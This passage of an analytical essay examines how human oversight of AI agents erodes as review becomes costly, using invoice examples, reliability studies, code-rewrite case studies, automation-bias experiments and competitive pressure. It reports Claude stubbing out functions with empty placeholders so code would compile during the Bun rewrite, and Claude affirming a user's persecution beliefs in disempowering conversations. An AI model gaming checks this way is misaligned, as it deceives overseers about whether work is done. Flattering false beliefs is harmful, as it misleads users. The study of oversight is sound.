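Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that requiring a person to approve every action usually destroys much of the benefit of automation. The reviewer then either starts approving actions without really checking them, or the system is "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They therefore do not rely on human review to keep AI under control. This is a considerable concession from two prominent defenders of the view that people can stay in control, since approval by a person is probably the first safeguard most managers would think of.

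Competition pushes companies to cut *c*, the cost of a review, and a company that does so without checking the effect on *d*, the share of errors caught, is left with a rubber stamp. Suppose the clerk spends 20 seconds on each invoice instead of three minutes. A review now costs about 22 cents, but if she catches only 5% of errors, the threshold rises to about 0.9%. Hasty review is therefore worse value than careful review, even though it costs a ninth as much. A company may keep it anyway because a person still approves every payment, which may satisfy an auditor.

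Narayanan and Kapoor prefer methods that fall between having a person approve everything and trusting the AI system completely. Besides monitoring and automatic stops, they suggest periodic audits and systems that learn when to pass a decision to a person.

Such methods can cost far less than reviewing everything. Suppose the invoice agent makes 20 errors a month, and 10 of them involve the 200 invoices with new or changed bank details. The error rate is 5% in that group and about 0.1% in the rest. The table compares the monthly cost of four arrangements, assuming a careful audit costs $10 an invoice.

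| Arrangement | Cost of checking | Errors prevented | Loss from the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Review every invoice | $20,000 | 16 | $2,000 | $22,000 |
| Review the 200 with new bank details | $400 | 8 | $6,000 | $6,400 |
| The same, plus an audit of 100 others after payment | $1,400 | 8 | $6,000 | $7,400 |

Selective review is the cheapest option, and it prevents half as many errors as full review for a fiftieth of the checking cost. The audit is meant to show when the error rate has changed, so in an ordinary month it will probably find nothing. If a model update raised the rate to 5%, a random sample of 100 payments would almost certainly include an error, but if the rate rose only to 0.5%, the sample would include one about 39% of the time.

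A monthly audit may still come too late. The invoice agent handles about 500 bills each working day, so a faulty update that made 10% of payments wrong would cost $25,000 a day, or $500,000 over 20 working days. A simple program could compare each payment with the purchase order and stop the agent at the sixth mismatch in a day. If every error showed up as a mismatch, that would happen after about 60 payments and $3,000 of losses. But the program wouldn't catch a kind of error that its designers hadn't anticipated.

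These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that control doesn't require a person to approve every action. They give less support to the idea that the harm from errors will stop companies from handing over too much authority. Companies have a strong reason to hold back when an AI system makes frequent mistakes that harm the company itself. That reason weakens as mistakes become rare, and it is weaker still when the mistakes harm other people instead.

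### Measuring reliability as well as accuracy

To decide when a person must review an AI agent's work, a company needs to know how often the agent fails, and preferably where. Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks for a simulated airline. They ran each task five times, reworded its instructions five ways, changed data formats, and made tools fail at random.

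One of the twelve measures shows why accuracy isn't enough. The score for each task is the share of runs that succeed, doubled, minus one, then squared, so a task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. If two AI agents each succeed 80% of the time, but one always fails on the same fifth of tasks and the other fails a fifth of the time on every task, the first scores 1 on every task and the second scores 0.36.

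Where the errors occur would change what the manufacturer should review. The invoice agent makes 100 errors a month in 10,000 documents, a rate of 1%. If it got every credit note from abroad wrong and made no other errors, a clerk could check just those 100 notes for $200. If the errors could turn up anywhere, she would have to check all 10,000 documents for $20,000.

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose rapidly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general ones. AI agents coped well with broken tools but were often sensitive to harmless changes in wording. Larger models were frequently no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways.

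Their results also bear on whether an AI agent can decide when to call a person. Newer models are better calibrated, which means that when they report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. But a company that wants to review only doubtful cases needs the agent to report lower confidence on the tasks it gets wrong. A model that reported 99% confidence in every payment would be perfectly calibrated if 99% of the payments were correct, but the clerk couldn't use its confidence to choose which ones to review. Newer models were generally better at separating their successes from their failures on the airline tasks, but not on the general ones, where some of the most recent models were worse.

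The overall score leaves out safety, which Rabanser and colleagues report separately so that an average can't hide a rare disaster. The newest models did much better on safety, with markedly fewer rule violations on the airline tasks. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation in every model, which is discouraging for anyone automating payments. The study used one software set-up for each group of tasks and relied on a language model to judge violations, so its figures are a poor guide to any particular company's error rate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of even newer models on the research group's own office work. None of the six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the group's standard for an employee.

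Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of reliability for an AI agent before moving it out of a trial, and raise those levels as the agent gains autonomy. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but is unacceptable when nobody checks its work.

Showing that an error rate is low takes a lot of checking. If a careful auditor examines *n* random payments and finds no errors, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. It would need 600 error-free payments to show that the rate is below 0.5%. To show that it is below 0.005%, the threshold for $50,000 losses, it would need 60,000, or six months of invoices. The developer may well have replaced the model by then. A company that drops review for the costliest errors because the formula permits it is therefore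 mostly guessing the error rate.

### When there is too much to read

AI work is becoming cheaper much faster than human attention. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another could do so for $0.0004. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new. After two years, the decline slows to about fivefold a year.

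The price of AI work doesn't appear in the review threshold, but it affects how much of the bill goes to review. If the invoice agent costs 30 cents an invoice and review costs $2, review makes up 87% of the total. After one 13-fold fall in the agent's price, it makes up 99%, and a manager who wants to save more has almost nothing else to cut. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice. One reader replied to their article that the price of trusted work, which includes the person who signs it off, would probably fall much more slowly.

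The manufacturer receives the same number of invoices however cheap the AI agent becomes, but in software, cheaper work also means more of it. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines and that one engineer supervised the work, which took 11 days. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once, writing 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

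The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. An engineer carefully reviewing 400 lines an hour would need about 2,500 hours to read them all, well over a year of full-time work. At 2,000 lines an hour, which is closer to skimming, it would take 63 working days. To finish within the 11 days, Sumner would have had to read more than one line every second without sleeping. Both reading speeds are assumptions, but at any plausible speed, having one person review everything would have used up most of the time saved.

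Sumner read much of the code beside the original, but he relied mainly on other methods. Bun's existing test suite, with more than a million individual checks, was written in a third language, so he could run the same tests on the new version. Two further copies of Claude reviewed every change. He also watched the process for most of the 11 days and corrected it when it went wrong. Once, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He instructed the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and Claude stopped using them within hours.

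The translation passed every test on six platforms before Sumner merged it, but it still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, a necessary line of code ran in test builds but was missing from the version for users. In another, Claude had left in a temporary value that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects exceeded. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed a year to do the same work, and nobody knows how many mistakes they would have made.

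Bun is a favourable case for replacing human review with tests. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) points out that the old program serves as a specification for a rewrite, although AI agents tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. New software has no earlier version to check against. Sumner could also tolerate some errors because he merged the code well before its official release. He could repair mistakes found in that period, whereas a payment to a thief may be gone in seconds.

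GitHub's rewrite of the software behind its Copilot coding agent went more slowly, with people reviewing the work along the way. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of that size wasn't affordable before AI agents. According to Engineer's Codex, the AI cost around $120,000 and Toub spent roughly three weeks on the project. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team moved more than 800,000 lines in 14.5 weeks through 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a team can examine before accepting. Each pull request averaged more than 6,000 lines, which would take about two working days to read carefully at 400 lines an hour. Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but no human read all of it, according to Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*.

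A Microsoft team routinely uses selective review. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) reports that nine engineers working on the product merged 1,211 pull requests on 21 October 2026. If they had divided the reviews equally over an eight-hour day, they would have had about three and a half minutes for each change. Instead, automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change, while people concentrated on risky changes and those where the checks or reviewers disagreed. Disagreement is a useful signal because it doesn't depend on an AI agent's opinion of its own work.

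Other projects have had good reason to keep people involved. Microsoft found that 67.9% of an AI coding agent's pull requests to its .NET project succeeded, compared with 87.1% of those from its own staff. Microsoft warns that the two groups did different kinds of work, and a team may abandon a change for reasons other than error. But if even a small share of the agent's unsuccessful pull requests, about 32% of its total, were mistakes, the error rate would be far above the level at which careful review is no longer worthwhile.

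AI agents also work for longer without a person stepping in, so small errors have more chances to accumulate. During the Bun project, agents made 798 separate changes between one and four in the morning on 6 May. Suppose an agent makes an uncorrected mistake in 0.1% of its steps. The chance of at least one mistake is about 2% over the 20 steps needed for an invoice, and 63% over 1,000 steps. Tests that run during the work can reduce this risk by catching mistakes before later steps depend on them. A person who looks only at the final result may not be able to tell where it went wrong.

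### AI systems that review other AI systems

Using a second AI system as the reviewer is becoming routine. In August 2026, GitHub announced that its AI reviewer could automatically check very large pull requests and those written by AI agents, including GitHub's own agents (GitHub, 2026).

An AI reviewer can be worthwhile even if it misses more than a person does. Suppose it charges 2 cents an invoice and catches 60% of errors. It pays for itself down to an error rate of about 0.007%, compared with 0.5% for the clerk. With 100 wrong payments a month at $500 each, the company's choices look like this:

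| Reviewer | Cost of review | Wrong payments that go out | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 100 | $50,000 |
| Clerk | $20,000 | 20 | $30,000 |
| AI reviewer | $200 | 40 | $20,200 |
| AI reviewer, then clerk | $20,200 | 8 | $24,200 |

The AI reviewer cuts the error rate the clerk faces from 1% to 0.4%. This is below her threshold, so she is no longer worth her cost. The company saves most by removing her, but the number of wrong payments that go out then doubles from 20 to 40, even though the invoice agent itself hasn't changed. If suppliers bear part of the loss, they will be worse off than when the clerk checked the invoices.

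The last row assumes that the clerk finds errors the AI reviewer missed as easily as any others. A different problem arises when the reviewer is a copy of the model that did the work, since copies tend to share faults. Bun offers some evidence that a copy can still be useful. Sumner gave the reviewing copies only the changed code, without the reasoning behind it, and told them to assume it was wrong. The copies found serious memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. However, the 19 regressions got past two such reviewers, and their catch rate can't be calculated because Sumner doesn't report how many errors they caught in total.

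As AI systems take over the work and the first round of review, people shift to deciding what the systems should do and what they may not do. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their essay that a growing share of human jobs would be specifying tasks for AI systems and controlling them. Engineers on the Copilot Cowork team already work much like this. They write specifications and set security boundaries, and Brekelmans says that AI agents could propose changes but "could not decide what was allowed to happen".

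That arrangement works only if people themselves check the boundaries. Before merging a million lines of code, more than he could have read, Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running and that Claude had not skipped them. Similarly, the finance manager can't review 10,000 invoices, but in an afternoon she can try to make the invoice agent exceed its payment limit and feed it enough bad invoices to see whether the automatic stop works.

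## Checking whether people still decide when AI advises

Testing whether a manager still decides which payments to approve is harder than testing an AI invoice agent's payment limit, which a company can do in an afternoon. If she would approve whatever the agent recommended, the agent has real authority over those payments, even though it has no formal authority.

A manager's approvals can't show whether she is still making the decisions. When an AI correctly recommends a payment, a manager who checks the recommendation carefully and one who never looks at it will both approve the payment. They act differently only when the recommendation is wrong. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), it produces errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they miss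 a problem that the system didn't flag. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who traced over-reliance in aviation, medicine and military work to the way people divide limited attention. If they are right, a conscientious manager is also at risk when she is busy.

### Measuring how much the advice counts

When the advice is a number, researchers often use the weight of advice:

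> weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the manager expects a repair to cost $100, the AI system advises $140, and she settles on $130. She has moved $30 of the $40 towards the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean that she adopted it fully.

The formula works only if she wrote down an estimate before seeing the advice, and it fails when her estimate matches the advice, because the denominator is zero. An average can also mislead. If half of a company's managers ignore the advice and the other half copy it, the average weight is 0.5, the same as if everyone split the difference. The weight also doesn't show whether she was right to change her estimate. If the repair really cost $140, she should have changed it more.

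For yes-or-no decisions, a count of overrides doesn't show whether a reviewer is catching the AI system's errors. Suppose the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and a reviewer overrides it 40 times. Her override rate of 4% is close to the error rate of 5%, but some or all of the 40 cases may be ones the system got right, so the company also needs to check which cases she overrode.

| | AI system was wrong | AI system was right |
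|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrode it | 10 | 30 |
| Reviewer accepted its advice | 40 | 920 |

She caught 10 of the 50 errors, or 20%, which is better than chance, since 40 random overrides would have caught about two. But if each of her 30 mistaken overrides turned a right decision into a wrong one, 70 cases end badly, compared with 50 without her review. She may still be worth employing if the errors she catches cost much more than the ones she introduces. For example, if a wrong payment costs $500 and a needless delay costs $50, her overrides save $5,000 and waste $1,500.

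To fill in this table, a company has to know which recommendations were wrong, and it usually doesn't. An experimenter can instead vary the advice at random and see whether people's decisions change with it.

### Experiments with chatbots

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot. They didn't know that it gave the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others, at random. They opened it for just over half of the puzzles, and then followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong.

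The second figure overstates the harm, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly, including puzzles for which they never opened it. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points overall. If it had no effect on puzzles for which people didn't open the chatbot, it lowered accuracy by roughly 27 points on the puzzles for which they did, which is still a large effect. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by 11.7 points, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

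Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to discount a bad adviser. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for whatever answer the researchers had assigned. On the first four, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student, and students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, it persuaded 95% of the students it had always advised correctly and 61% of those it had always misled. Each student had been unsure about the fifth question, so the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

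Without feedback, a consistently wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%. The difference was not reliable, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. This is a problem for the finance manager, who may learn of a wrong payment weeks later or never. Even the students who got feedback could not tell why the model was so often wrong, and they rated honest error and an instruction to mislead as about equally likely.

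Other experiments find that people defer to AI much less, or too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of 3.9% among the cadets and 9.0% among the public. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Jones and colleagues cite older work on both aversion and its opposite, algorithm appreciation, so neither is a fixed human trait.

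Low rates also need careful interpretation. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI system's side. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 out of 560. But an expert could make this mistake only when her first judgement was right and the AI system was wrong, so the rate among those cases must be higher.

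People's opinions of an adviser are a poor measure of its influence on their decisions. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* that participants rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but made the same decisions about donating money whether they had talked to an AI system, a person or nobody.

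### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

If people deferred to AI advice exactly when they should, a person with an AI adviser would do at least as well as either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments to test this. On average, the pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, person or AI system, did better alone. Two tasks from one of the studies show how a pair can either beat the better of the two or fall short of it.

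| Task | AI system alone | Person alone | Person with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people decided independently, but they would have gained four points by copying the AI system every time. With the birds, the AI system was weaker than they were, and they improved on its results. Across the experiments, pairs did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone when the person was the better of the two, and 0.54 worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

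Better models have not removed the shortfall. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Pairs of a person and an AI system scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.35 below whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI system alone, so the estimate of the shortfall comes from a small part of the evidence. Pairs did better when they divided the work, which suggests giving people the parts of a task they do best instead of asking them to check the AI's work on all of it.

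Some of the shortfall may come from how researchers run experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. When people saw the AI system's explanations but never learned the correct answers, the pairs fell 0.31 short. When people had both, the pairs came out 0.30 ahead, though the true difference could be zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them may explain the result. Still, an explanation probably helps people little if they never find out whether it was true.

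### Judges who can override a score

Bail judges in many American courts see an algorithm's risk score and recommendation, and may ignore both. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would make if it released the same share of defendants, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look inaccurate. Because nobody can observe how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, they estimated this using the court's near-random assignment of cases to judges.

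Overrides raised the rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a court that counted overrides could not have told them apart. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing about a different defendant's violent arrest.

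The medical evidence that Angelova and colleagues review is similarly mixed. One study found that most departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, perhaps because they knew more.

People may also defer for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Judges in Kentucky already saw defendants' risk scores before June 2011. They then began to receive recommendations too, but only for cases below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). The economist Alex Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The judges already knew the risk scores, so she suggests that the recommendations worked partly by reducing judges' liability for mistakes.

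Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. A finance manager is in the same position if an auditor will ask her to explain only the recommendations she rejects.

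### What "Who's in Charge?" found in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often people hand over decisions in ordinary life. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for such cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Claude's developer, Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, they had one AI model filter out irrelevant conversations and another rate the rest.

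Under one definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. For example, someone using an AI system to help decide whether to support a building project might believe that the site is scrubland when it is a forest. She might know that it is a forest but absorb the AI system's view of how much forests matter. Or she might value the forest but, because she is short of time, send a comment the AI system wrote, which misstates her position.

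A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message the AI system had written.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
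| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

The last column includes conversations with only moderate potential. 0.076% of 100 million daily conversations would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. In typical severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that people were persecuting him, declared a partner "toxic", or wrote message after message for a user to send to someone he was dating.

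Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more approval than average. Approval fell well below average only when there were signs that users had acted against their values, often with regret. Users who had come to believe something false remained pleased. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor way to detect this problem, and a company that trains a model to earn high ratings may encourage it. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues could not establish why.

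The percentages are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time, which is a loose test for such a rare category. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The method also misses cases, because people who come to regret a decision seldom return to the same conversation to mention it.

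Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from deference, since children often defer wisely to their parents, and patients to their doctors. They count deference as disempowering only if it leads people to hold false beliefs, adopt values that aren't their own or act in ways they wouldn't endorse. By that standard, a manager who approves every payment an AI recommends is not disempowered as long as the payments are correct and she wants them made. But she has stopped deciding, and if the recommendations got worse, she would approve the bad ones too. The low rates of disempowerment in the study are some reassurance about harm to users, but they don't measure how much authority has moved to AI systems at work.

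### One adviser for millions of people

When millions of people consult the same AI model, its mistakes reach all of them together, whereas one accountant's bad advice affects only that accountant's clients. Suppose 1,000 companies each receive the same new type of forged invoice. If each company has its own clerk, and the clerks independently miss 10% of forgeries, about 100 companies will pay. If all the companies defer to one model that misses one type of forgery in ten, the average across types is still 100, but all 1,000 pay when the forgery is the type the model misses, and none pay otherwise. Criminals would have a strong reason to look for that type. A manager who asks a colleague for a second opinion may not get an independent one, because the colleague may have consulted the same model.

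Leanings add up in the same way. Lazar points out that slight influence over each of very many people can amount to considerable power over them as a group. In an evenly divided electorate of 10 million, an adviser that moved half a per cent of voters from one side to the other would create a majority of 100,000. Human advisers have leanings too, but theirs differ and partly cancel out. Covert political argument had only a weak effect in Velez and colleagues' experiment, which is a reason to doubt that any given model has much influence of this kind, but even a weak effect could matter in a close election.

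Shared advice also wastes the benefit of having people and AI systems judge a problem independently. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than either alone because people and the models made different errors, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Berger and colleagues note that such gains are well documented when researchers combine independent judgements statistically. A doctor who reads the AI system's diagnosis first and adopts it contributes no independent judgement to combine with it.

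### When deference is right

None of this makes independence valuable in itself, and overriding a better adviser harms people. At the rate Angelova and colleagues found, judges' overrides led to about 240 additional cases of misconduct for every 10,000 defendants released. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) also accepts that deferring to AI may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate.

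As an adviser improves, a person's objections become less likely to be right, even if her skill stays the same. Suppose the manager objects to half of all wrong payments and to 3% of correct ones. If the invoice agent gets 1% of 10,000 payments wrong, she objects to 50 wrong payments and 297 correct ones, so about one objection in seven is justified. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.2%, only about one in 31 is. When she doubts a payment, she should phone the supplier and reject the payment only if the call confirms her doubt. If she ignored her doubts instead, every wrong payment would go through.

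She can also accept a prediction and still decide for herself what to do about it. A risk score may identify the defendants most likely to miss court, but it can't determine how many people a city should jail to prevent missed hearings. Angelova and colleagues' comparison depends on this distinction, because it holds each judge's release rate fixed and tests only which defendants the judge chose to release. Similarly, the manager could accept the invoice agent's estimate that a supplier will tolerate late payment and still insist on paying small suppliers early.

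### Keeping the reviewer's judgement real

People rely less on AI advice when they have to decide before seeing it, according to research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises. Deciding first on every invoice would cancel the saving from automation, but the manager could do it for 100 random invoices a month, which would take five hours at three minutes each. Her first answers would also provide the starting point needed to calculate the weight of advice.

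If the company plants false invoices to measure her catch rate, their explanations should be as fluent as the real ones. The bank's software should block these payments in case she approves them. Some of the planted cases should be valid invoices that the agent appears to reject, or she could score well by objecting to everything. One month's results give only a rough estimate. If she caught four of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%.

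A person who makes decisions with AI advice should learn the results quickly. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, immediate feedback and a 20-cent bonus for each correct answer raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People still followed most of the wrong advice, and because the experiment combined the bonus with the feedback, it can't show which one helped.

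Extra time probably helps only if the reviewer can use it to find something out, for instance by opening the delivery record or calling the warehouse. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per puzzle, accuracy fell, but those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often as people with no limit did (72.3% and 74.6%). The pathology experts also followed bad advice equally often under time pressure, although their estimates were then further off.

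Disagreeing must also be easy. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when a correction took extra effort. If the manager can approve a payment with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, she has an incentive to approve it just to save time. A third button that sends the payment to a colleague would also help, because AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026).

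If she has all of this and still misses most of the planted errors month after month, the company should stop counting her approval as a safeguard and set the invoice agent's payment limits as if the agent were making payments alone.

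## Competition and the least cautious users

A manufacturer that caps its invoice agent's payments and tests its reviewers every month has costs that its rivals may not have. Suppose a competitor lets its own AI agent pay every bill on arrival. The competitor saves the cost of review and gets better prices by paying promptly. It can then undercut the manufacturer, which has to do the same or lose orders. This can happen even if every finance manager in the industry would prefer to keep checking payments, because a company that keeps checking loses orders once its rivals stop. People's ability to limit what they delegate is therefore little reassurance when using it loses them business.

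*Cognitive Debt* (2026) expresses this pressure as a formula. A producer's payoff in each period is

> payoff = output − χ × max(0, average output − own output)

where χ measures how heavily the market punishes anyone who falls behind, for example through lower pay. Nobody pays the penalty when everyone keeps up, but the threat of it makes producers adopt more AI than is good for them as a group.

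Adding a cost of errors to the formula shows how a race could start. Suppose a cautious company produces 100 a month. Delegating more to AI would raise its output to 120 but cause errors that cost it 25. If no rival delegates, the company earns 100 by staying cautious and 95 by delegating, so it stays cautious. If every rival delegates, a cautious company falls 20 behind and, with χ at 0.5, earns only 90, so it delegates too and earns 95. Delegating becomes the better choice once more than half the industry has done so. Every company then ends up with 95 instead of 100, and none can gain by going back alone. As in Granovetter's threshold model, a few early movers could determine the outcome.

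*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar result for companies that replace workers with AI and so destroy some of the demand they all depend on. Each company expects to win market share by automating more than its rivals, but the gains cancel out when all of them do it. Better AI makes the problem worse. The paper also cites a finding by Bastani and Cachon that motivating people to oversee AI effectively becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI grows more reliable, which would compound the effect of review's falling value.

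Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which an automated check replaces most requests for the user's approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business users who adopted it submit about 25% more pull requests. This figure comes from a product announcement, and the adopters may already have been more productive.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Half agreed that they sometimes approved AI-written code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who agreed more strongly also tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others, though the correlation was weak (0.21). One developer said that the AI made more work than it saved, but that "we are very pressured to use it".

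### Chief executives "on paper"

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025, Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan discussed where this pressure might lead. Cotra was then a senior adviser at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

Narayanan doubted that running a successful company is a capability an AI system could simply have, because success depends on an edge over competitors, and competitors can all use copies of the same model. Cotra agreed that AI would raise the standard for everyone, but she thought people might then be unable to compete unless they left high-level strategy to AI. They would be "CEOs on paper", obliged to let AI make every decision because all the other companies did.

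"I think we're definitely headed for that world," Narayanan said. "I'm just not sure it's a safety risk." He compared AI to the internet, which no company could now compete without. As AI took over some tasks, he expected jobs to shift gradually, over decades, towards whatever it couldn't yet do. He thought it was too early to worry about companies run entirely by AI, and doubted that anyone could usefully imagine them, just as nobody in the 1760s could have predicted electricity or computers.

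The internet is a good comparison for how much a company can depend on AI, but not for who makes the company's decisions. A company that can't work without the internet still chooses its own suppliers, whereas Cotra's chief executive has only formal authority and her AI systems really decide. Narayanan's answer is also in some tension with his warning to Kokotajlo about AI systems that hold legal authority and wealth. He could reply that even a chief executive in name only has the legal authority to take the decisions back. But she would do so knowing that her company would then fall behind its rivals.

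Cotra also expects less time to adapt. She worries that AI companies will use their systems mainly to speed up their own research, so that the rest of the world sees little change until a sudden jump, perhaps within a few years. She asked Narayanan what he would think if AI companies were deferring broadly to their systems, including on procurement and significant sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views.

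He similarly said it would "definitely be a big shift" if, by 2025 or 2026, a general personal assistant could send emails and book flights well enough that people would want to use it. Meta's Muse now does both, so at least part of that condition has been met. But far fewer people use Muse each week than have set up accounts, which suggests that many don't yet find it worth relying on.

### The last adopter and the first

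Cotra thought that she and Narayanan were asking different questions. The pace of full automation depends on the most conservative adopters, for instance in medicine and law, because AI can't replace every job until they accept it. But one adopter is enough to cause the first explosive consequences. She was thinking especially of illegitimate and harmful uses, which regulation and customers' preferences do much less to slow.

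Suppose 200 organisations hand over some kind of authority to AI systems, the quickest after one year and the slowest after 20. Full automation takes 20 years, but if one careless organisation is enough to cause a disaster, the disaster could happen after the first year. Narayanan's evidence that institutions adopt technology slowly is mostly about typical adopters, so it provides little reassurance about the first.

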